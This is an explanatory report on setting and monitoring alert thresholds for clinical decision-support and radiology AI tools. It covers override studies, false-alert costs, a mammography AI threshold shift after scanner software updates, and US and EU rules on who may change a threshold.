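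Removing a severity tier is closer to raising a threshold. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes an urban medical centre that stopped showing interaction alerts below the "severe" level. The share of drug orders that raised any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Before the change, clinicians accepted 5.3% of alerts.

Acceptance rates are a poor way to judge such a change. If clinicians had never accepted any of the removed alerts and kept accepting the same number of the others, the acceptance rate would rise from 5.3% to about 8.5% without anyone paying more attention. The same problem affects a study cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%, but that would also happen if the hospital had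 removed half of its alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists had always overridden.

It can be hard to agree on which alerts to remove. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether a hospital could safely switch off 24 interaction alerts that doctors often overrode. Switching them off throughout the hospital was problematic because doctors' knowledge of the drugs varied and departments differed in what they routinely monitored. An alert about a drug that can build up in the blood adds little on a ward that already measures the drug's level, but it may be the only safeguard on another ward. The researchers suggest studying alerts that depend on the clinician's specialty or knowledge.

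### Overrides by rank in Seoul

Alerts could also depend on the doctor's seniority, assuming experienced doctors need fewer. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, examined 102,887 drug alerts over 18 months in the emergency department of a large teaching hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as a line of text in the order form, so they did not stop the doctor from continuing.

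| Rank | Doctors | Alerts | Alerts per doctor | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 357 | 93,022 | 261 | 64% |
| Fellows | 154 | 8,174 | 53 | 61% |
| Faculty | 100 | 1,691 | 17 | 56% |

Faculty members were less likely than residents to override an alert, even after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for specialty, the patient's complaint and urgency, and the types of alert and drug. The adjusted odds of an override were 27% lower for faculty.

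The study did not determine which overrides were right, so residents may have dismissed more false alerts, more correct ones or both. Their higher override rate therefore does not show that they need fewer alerts. Residents also received 90% of all alerts and about 15 times as many per person as faculty. If overload causes overriding, their higher rate may be due to the number of alerts they received rather than their lack of experience.

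Residents also adjusted their orders after far more alerts than faculty did, about 33,300 compared with about 750. If even a small share of those changes prevented an error, removing alerts for residents could do more harm than removing them for faculty. Some of the residents' orders may not have been their own decisions, since senior doctors often tell residents what to prescribe.

Yoo and colleagues conclude instead that experienced doctors still need help from the software. Their data don't prove this either, because a faculty member who follows an alert may be making a needless change.

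Override rates varied more with the patient's complaint than with the doctor's rank. Doctors overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting. Override rates were lower for the most urgent patients (57%) than for the least urgent (69%). These differences may mean that some alerts were less relevant to minor injuries, but only a review of the cases could confirm that.

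Other studies don't show a consistent effect of experience. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites one in which users with different levels of experience did not differ in which alerts they accepted. It also repeats van der Sijs and colleagues' warning against switching off alerts for experts, because even experts who know a drug well make mistakes through distraction and forgetfulness. In New York, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, but still accepted fewer than 1% of them.

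### The time cost of a false flag

In radiology, a dismissed alert also takes up reading time. In *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a false flag for brain haemorrhage lengthened reading by a median of 1 minute 14 seconds. The study covered 61,704 consecutive head CTs that US Department of Veterans Affairs radiologists read remotely, some before and some after the department installed the detection software. RSNA's *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (2024) identifies the software as Avicenna.ai's CINA and records no industry funding.

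The flag may not account for all of the extra time. Radiologists there blame many false flags on calcium deposits, patient movement and streaks in the image. These could slow down a careful reader even without the software. But reading time doesn't include the time a colleague spends giving a second opinion.

The total time spent on false flags depends heavily on specificity. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found specificities from 83% to 97.7% in published studies of haemorrhage software. Those rates would produce between 23 and 170 false flags per 1,000 scans without bleeding. At 74 seconds each, the flags would take between 28 minutes and three and a half hours.

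Based on the same figure, the 69 extra false alerts from the lower threshold in the invented batch of head CTs would take roughly 85 minutes, or about 43 minutes for each of the two extra bleeds it catches. Many departments would probably accept that if radiologists would otherwise miss those bleeds, but fewer would if the software only helped radiologists make the diagnosis slightly sooner.

### What 65 teleradiologists thought

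*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used this software. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

| Statement | All (65) | Neuroradiologists (23) | Others (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
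| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% | 0% | 4.8% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| Time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 33.8% | 52.2% | 23.8% |
| False alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% | 17.4% | 38.1% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% | 30.4% | 38.1% |
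| I look less carefully after a negative AI result | 6.2% | 0% | 9.5% |

The 81.5% of radiologists who did not agree include those who answered "neutral", so not all of them found false alerts too frequent. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong complaints may have been more likely to respond.

The 3.1% figure is a bad sign for software meant to catch what a radiologist has overlooked, because it can do that only when it disagrees with the radiologist. A radiologist may still look again without trusting the alert, and about a third of the respondents thought the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed. Legal worries may also make some radiologists reluctant to dismiss an alert, since almost a third felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software.

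Neuroradiologists were about twice as likely as the others to think that the software wasn't worth the time lost to false alerts. Del Gaizo and colleagues had chosen this comparison in advance as their main test. The others more often reported second-guessing themselves, but that difference could be due to chance. A department might consider showing neuroradiologists fewer alerts, but it would first need to know how many bleeds they find because of the software.

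Radiologists may also misjudge their own behaviour. Only four of the 65 said they looked less carefully after a negative result, yet in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell sharply on cancers the software had missed.

### Embolism alerts by shift and over time

If tired radiologists respond differently to alerts, a department might want a different threshold at night. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) compared radiologists' diagnoses with an AI's results on 53,880 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at a US academic health system.

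| Shift | Rejected the AI's positive result | Diagnosed an embolism despite a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Day (7 am to 3 pm) | 18.5% | 1.8% |
| Evening (3 pm to 11 pm) | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Night (11 pm to 7 am) | 15.4% | 1.7% |

Radiologists rejected slightly fewer alerts at night, but the differences between shifts could be due to chance. Rejection rates were also similar on weekends and weekdays. These results give no reason to set a separate threshold for nights.

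The rejection rates don't show that radiologists were equally accurate on every shift, because the study measured agreement and had no independent diagnosis to compare with. If tired night readers accepted some false alerts and dismissed an equal number of correct ones, their rejection rate would be the same as if they had made no errors.

As radiologists gained experience with the software, the share of its positive results they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second, then stayed roughly level. Desensitisation would instead have raised the rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations, with opposite implications for patients. Radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have begun to defer to the software too readily.

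Radiologists in this setting also saw few false alerts. The software flagged about 11% of scans, and radiologists rejected about one flag for every 60 scans they read. The stable rejection rate therefore doesn't show how they would respond to a lower threshold that produced five or ten times as many false alerts.

Rejection rates varied much more between radiologists than between shifts. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none. Part of that spread is chance, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans had a median of only seven. With about one scan in ten flagged, many of them would have seen one alert or none. Years since medical school had no clear relationship with agreement.

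### Do more false alerts cause more missed findings?

None of these studies shows that more false alerts lead clinicians to dismiss more correct ones. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of false alerts and count how many correct ones clinicians dismiss. The New York study comes closest to varying the number of alerts, but it and the Seoul study counted all overrides, right and wrong. The teleradiology studies measured time and opinions, and the embolism study measured agreement.

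In a smaller study cited by Ancker and colleagues, experts reviewed charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This supports the overload explanation, but patients whose orders set off many alerts at once are probably also harder to treat, which could itself lead to more errors.

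Even modest fatigue could cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In the invented batch of head CTs, the software raises 17 correct alerts at the higher threshold and 19 at the lower. Suppose radiologists would miss these bleeds without an alert, and they act on 90% of correct alerts at the higher threshold. They would then find about 15.3 bleeds. To find as many at the lower threshold, they would have to act on at least 80.5% of correct alerts. If the 69 extra false alerts reduced that share from 90% to 75%, radiologists would find about one bleed fewer than at the higher threshold and spend more time on false alerts.

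The New York figure implies a much smaller drop. Acceptance there was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, but the lower threshold adds only about 0.07 alerts per scan. At the same rate, the share of correct alerts that radiologists act on would fall from 90% to about 88%, and the lower threshold would keep its advantage. But the 30% figure comes from primary care clinicians who typically got about three reminders per visit, so it may not hold for radiologists who see an alert on only a small share of scans. The reader experiments can't settle this, because they measured responses over a few dozen cases, probably too few for fatigue to build up.

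A hospital could measure the effect by randomly assigning one of two thresholds to each week. Radiologists who don't know which threshold was in use would then reread the scans with dismissed alerts to count how many showed disease. If radiologists dismiss the same share of correct alerts under both thresholds, the department can choose between them based only on checking time and missed cases.

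## Case reports and rules on changing a threshold after installation

A threshold can stop working even if nobody changes it or the AI software. This happened in the Scottish screening programme that Ciurescu and colleagues cite for its 48.3% recall rate.

### An upgrade to the mammography machines

De Vries and colleagues, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 past mammograms from NHS Grampian. Mia scores each mammogram from 0 to 1. At the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had actually recalled.

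The vendor used a sample of Grampian's mammograms to set a new threshold of 0.2938. At that threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines. The image files showed that each jump followed an update to the machine's own software. Mia's monthly recall rate would have been between 8.3% and 13.2% before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the first radiologist's sensitivity and specificity stayed almost the same.

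A mammography machine's software typically adjusts contrast, sharpens edges and smooths out noise before anyone sees the image. Radiologists adapt easily to small changes in these steps, but a neural network works from the pixel values. If it has learned that sharp, bright specks suggest cancer, extra sharpening can raise the score of a healthy breast. De Vries and colleagues say only that the update included enhancements that may have affected the images, so the exact cause is unclear.

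The vendor then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for mammograms taken before a machine's update and 0.4319 for those taken after it. As odds, the second is about twice the first. If the update affected all images alike, it raised a score of 0.27 to about 0.43.

The table covers the 45,444 mammograms that the vendor had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Preset threshold | Two new thresholds | First radiologist |
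|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

The upgrade explains little of the fall from 48.3% to 13.0%. About 82% of the mammograms came from machines that still had the old software, so the preset threshold must have been far too low for these machines from the start. The upgrade was a second problem, which the researchers noticed only after fixing the first.

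The new thresholds avoided about 760 false recalls for each additional cancer they missed, a trade-off most programmes would accept. But the vendor had chosen them to make sensitivity and specificity as close as possible, which ignores prevalence and the consequences of each kind of error. The recall rate was still above the 9% limit that UK programmes apply to readings by two radiologists, with a third settling disagreements. The vendor recommends using Mia together with human readers, who could reject many of the false alerts.

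Resetting a threshold fully corrects a shift in scores that leaves mammograms ranked in the same order. If the update had raised the scores of harmless specks more than those of tumours, some healthy women would have moved above women with cancer in the ranking, and no change of threshold could correct that. De Vries and colleagues report one area under the curve, 0.95, for both periods combined, so their results don't show whether the ranking got worse.

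Resetting a threshold also requires new cases. Screening had found only 66 cancers on the upgraded machines, so the vendor asked for 35 more cancer cases. It also had to count women as healthy without waiting three years for their next screening.

### False alerts after brain surgery

An upgrade can shift every score from a machine, but other errors affect only one kind of patient. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly and colleagues, 2023) describes how Aidoc's software flagged the head CTs of two patients in Miami for fresh bleeding after surgery.

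The first patient was a 69-year-old man whose pituitary tumour had been surgically removed through the nose. The software mistook packing material left behind after the surgery for blood. It also missed what may have been a small amount of real blood in the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, so the alert may have been correct that the scan showed blood, but for the wrong reason. The second patient was an 18-year-old with a brainstem tumour who had just received a shunt to drain fluid. The software flagged a dense area that was probably tumour, and he had an MRI to make sure.

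A higher threshold for postoperative scans would help only if surgical material scored lower than blood. Both look bright on CT, so their scores may overlap. A threshold high enough to remove the false alerts could then also remove alerts for real bleeds. The hospital would also need enough postoperative scans with bleeds to choose the threshold.

Excluding these scans is simpler. The hospital could use its operating records to keep a patient's scans away from the software for a set period after surgery. But it would lose every correct alert in a group for whom new bleeding is a serious danger, and their scans would wait behind flagged ones. Radiologists could prevent that wait by reading all recent postoperative scans early, which would cause little delay for other patients if there were few such scans. Alternatively, the hospital could keep the alerts and add a label such as "recent surgery"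 so that radiologists treat them with caution.

Cardoso and colleagues cite research in which postoperative cases made up as much as 24% of false positives. At the lower threshold in the invented batch of head CTs, excluding these cases would remove at most 240 false alerts per 10,000 scans. Raising the threshold avoids about 34 false alerts for each extra missed bleed, so exclusion would be the better choice only if it removed fewer than seven correct alerts per 10,000 scans. Two case reports aren't enough to estimate how many correct alerts would be lost, but a hospital could count them in its own records.

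### Testing thirteen triage models before launch

In a much larger check, Larson and colleagues tested 13 Aidoc models for 12 tasks at a US radiology practice between July 2022 and November 2024. *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology* (Hall, 2026) gives the total as 88,645 examinations.

The researchers compared the AI's accuracy with that of the radiologists' reports for each condition. AI was generally more sensitive, but radiologists generally had a higher PPV. The researchers also counted enhanced detections, which are findings the AI caught and the radiologist had missed. These occurred in 0.03% to 2.28% of examinations, depending on the model. Four radiologists separately judged how tedious each task was, how likely a radiologist was to miss the finding and how much a miss would matter.

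They combined these judgements with the accuracy results to predict each model's value. After launch, 54 of 125 radiologists answered a survey, and their ratings of the software agreed with the predictions for 10 of the 12 tasks. The survey could not show whether patients did better.

The model for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, was accurate, but most of its alerts were false because dissections were rare. Hall reports a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 98.9%, with dissections in only 0.3% of examinations. In 10,000 such examinations, the model would flag about 26 of 30 dissections and raise about 110 false alerts. This gives a PPV of about 19%, close to the study's 21.1% (the published inputs are rounded).

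Radiologists would find most of those 26 dissections without an alert. The study's gain-to-pain ratio, which weighs extra detections against false positives, was 0.03. If the ratio is the first divided by the second, radiologists would get about 33 false alerts for each dissection they would otherwise have missed, and would find about three extra dissections in 10,000 examinations. This calculation leaves out any time saved by reading the other 23 scans sooner, which is the purpose of triage software.

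A higher threshold would cut the false alerts, but it could also remove most of the benefit, because the dissections that radiologists miss are probably faint ones with low scores. The practice could instead run the model only on patients scanned for a suspected dissection. If 5% of them had one and the model's accuracy stayed the same, the PPV would be about 80%. However, radiologists who are already looking for a dissection are less likely to miss it, so the model might find even fewer extra cases.

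Smaller hospitals can't review tens of thousands of examinations. Jason Poff, one of the researchers, says reviewing 10 to 20 cases often gives a good sense of a model, especially cases where it disagrees with the radiologist. If one kind of mistake accounts for a tenth of all disagreements, a random sample of 20 disagreements has an 88% chance of including at least one. A review this small can reveal a problem with postoperative scans, but it can't measure sensitivity.

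### Telling 90% sensitivity from 95%

Suppose a hospital wants to show that a tool's sensitivity is better than 90%, and the true figure is 95%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the number of diseased cases it needs is:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05)² ≈ 238

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the chance of success, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the difference between the two sensitivities. The required number of diseased cases is large because misses are few. Among 238 diseased cases, a tool with 95% sensitivity misses about 12 and one with 90% sensitivity misses about 24, so the comparison depends on a difference of about a dozen patients.

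Comparing sensitivity before and after an upgrade takes about 435 diseased cases in each period, because both figures are then uncertain.

Collecting 238 cases would take seven weeks at Singapore General Hospital, where about five head CTs a day show bleeding. Collecting the same number of aortic dissections, at a prevalence of 0.3%, would take about 79,000 examinations, nearly as many as Larson and colleagues used for all their models together. A single hospital can't check a rare finding this way and has to rely on pooled data from many sites.

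Comparing two thresholds on the same scans is easier. The lower threshold flags every scan that the higher one does, so their results differ only on the scans that score between them.

### Setting a threshold and keeping watch on it

The framework in *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) starts with tests on the hospital's own data, followed by a limited trial, then full use with continued monitoring. Testing a threshold could begin with a silent trial on consecutive scans from every machine and department that will use the software. In such a trial, the alert rate alone would have revealed the problem with Mia's preset threshold within days.

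The hospital then picks a lower and a higher candidate threshold and has radiologists reread every scan that scores between them, without seeing the scores or the original reports. In the invented batch of 1,000 head CTs, 71 scans fall between the two thresholds, and two of them show bleeding. Collecting 20 such bleeds would take about 10,000 scans, but radiologists would have to reread only about 710. From the rereads, the hospital can calculate the number of false alerts for each extra case found and compare it with the number it is willing to accept. To estimate sensitivity, it also needs a random sample of scans below the lower threshold.

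Whoever approves the threshold should record that accepted number, the expected alert rate, the patients covered, and the software versions of the AI and the scanners. Grampian's mammography machines were all the same make and model, with no known differences when the study began. The US rule that calls for test results by imaging equipment, which FindLaw reproduces, might not have revealed the problem there, since a breakdown by model can hide a difference between software versions.

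After launch, the alert rate is the quickest warning of a shift because measuring it requires no diagnoses. If the AI normally flags about 11% of women, chance alone would rarely push the rate above 16% in a month when a machine takes 332 mammograms. The lowest monthly rate after Grampian's upgrade was 23.8%, in a month with 332 mammograms. A monthly chart for each machine would have shown the jump straight away, but an average across all machines would have diluted it because they were updated at different times.

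But when a disease is rare, sensitivity can fall without changing the alert rate much. If the dissection model began missing half of the dissections it used to find, it would raise about 123 alerts per 10,000 examinations instead of 136. Staff could easily attribute the difference to chance.

In triage, the hospital can list the cases in which radiologists reported disease and the software raised no alert. This list leaves out disease that both missed, which only later diagnoses or rereading can reveal. Rule-out is much harder to monitor. In the study of Mirai, about one in 840 mammograms that scored below 0.05 showed cancer, so a random sample of 1,000 of these mammograms would probably include only one or two with cancer.

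Some events should trigger a review even before performance figures are available, such as a new version of the AI or scanner software, a serious missed case, or a change in which patients get scanned. The people who maintain the scanners therefore have to tell the people responsible for the AI before they install an update.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a similar system for software that helps coordinate care, such as by arranging referrals. Every threshold has a version number. When the override rate exceeds a set ceiling, staff adjust the threshold outside live use, and the new value takes effect only after clinicians have reviewed cases. Wu and colleagues have tried parts of the system on past records but not in live care.

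### Who may change it

Under US rules, the limit is the use that FDA cleared. Under the definition reproduced by Innolitics, triage software may not remove scans from the reading queue. A hospital that skipped readings because of a triage tool's low scores would exceed the cleared use, however cautious its threshold.

Within the cleared use, a hospital can choose among the settings the manufacturer offers. Even a choice between two options can matter a great deal. In the study of mammograms in three risk groups, counting only "elevated" risk as positive would have cut the AI's recall rate from 41.8% to 14%, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

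If the manufacturer has fixed the threshold, the hospital has to ask the manufacturer to change it. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer must generally make a new submission if a change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new threshold may well be able to affect safety or effectiveness that much, since cutting sensitivity from 95% to 90% doubles missed cases.

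A manufacturer can get permission for such changes in advance. The final version of FDA's guidance (August 2025) recommends that a change control plan describe the planned changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Healthcare Dive adds that the plan should state whether changes will be the same everywhere or vary by clinical site. In principle, a plan could let a vendor set each hospital's threshold from local scans, provided the result passes tests that FDA has already reviewed. The plan could not turn a triage tool into a rule-out tool, because planned changes must stay within the intended use, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

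EU law is more explicit about people other than the manufacturer. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule for substantial changes to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. Changes the provider planned for in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to follow the instructions and monitor performance, but its high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

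A hospital that picks a setting listed in the instructions therefore remains a user. Its position is less clear if it receives the raw scores and writes its own filter to suppress alerts that score below a certain value. The filter leaves the vendor's software unchanged, but it has the same effect on patients as a higher threshold. The hospital would be wise to get the manufacturer's written agreement first.

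### Local adjustment or fixed settings

The case for local adjustment is strongest when a preset threshold clearly doesn't fit. Mia carried the CE mark, which indicates compliance with EU rules, but would have recalled nearly half of the women in Grampian. The same Epic sepsis score also meant different things in different health systems, and WHO tells tuberculosis programmes to calibrate locally before they start.

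Vendors' defaults can also differ widely. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a UK comparison of chest X-ray products in which extra false positives for tumours ranged from 10 to 2,039. Some of that range may come from differences in model quality rather than thresholds.

Fixed settings keep hospitals with few diseased cases from adjusting thresholds to fit chance variation in those cases. Staff also see false alerts every day but may never hear about a case the software missed, so their complaints will tend to push the threshold up. A hospital that changes the threshold can also no longer assume it will get the same results as trials of the original one.

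De Vries and colleagues think letting users set the threshold would help some centres, but that many would lack the data or expertise to do it well. Wu and colleagues would let sites vary their thresholds only within declared ranges. This would limit the damage from a bad local choice. But in Grampian the right threshold after the upgrade was almost four times the preset one, so a narrow range might have excluded it.

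The evidence a hospital needs depends on the size of the change. In Grampian, a few hundred mammograms were enough to show that something had gone wrong, and waiting for certainty about sensitivity would have meant months of needless alerts. Fine-tuning a threshold takes more data, and de Vries and colleagues suggest a national framework with shared data to help. Grampian's programme found about 150 cancers a year, so it would need about 19 months after an upgrade to collect 238. Ten programmes of that size with the same machines and software could collect that many in about two months.
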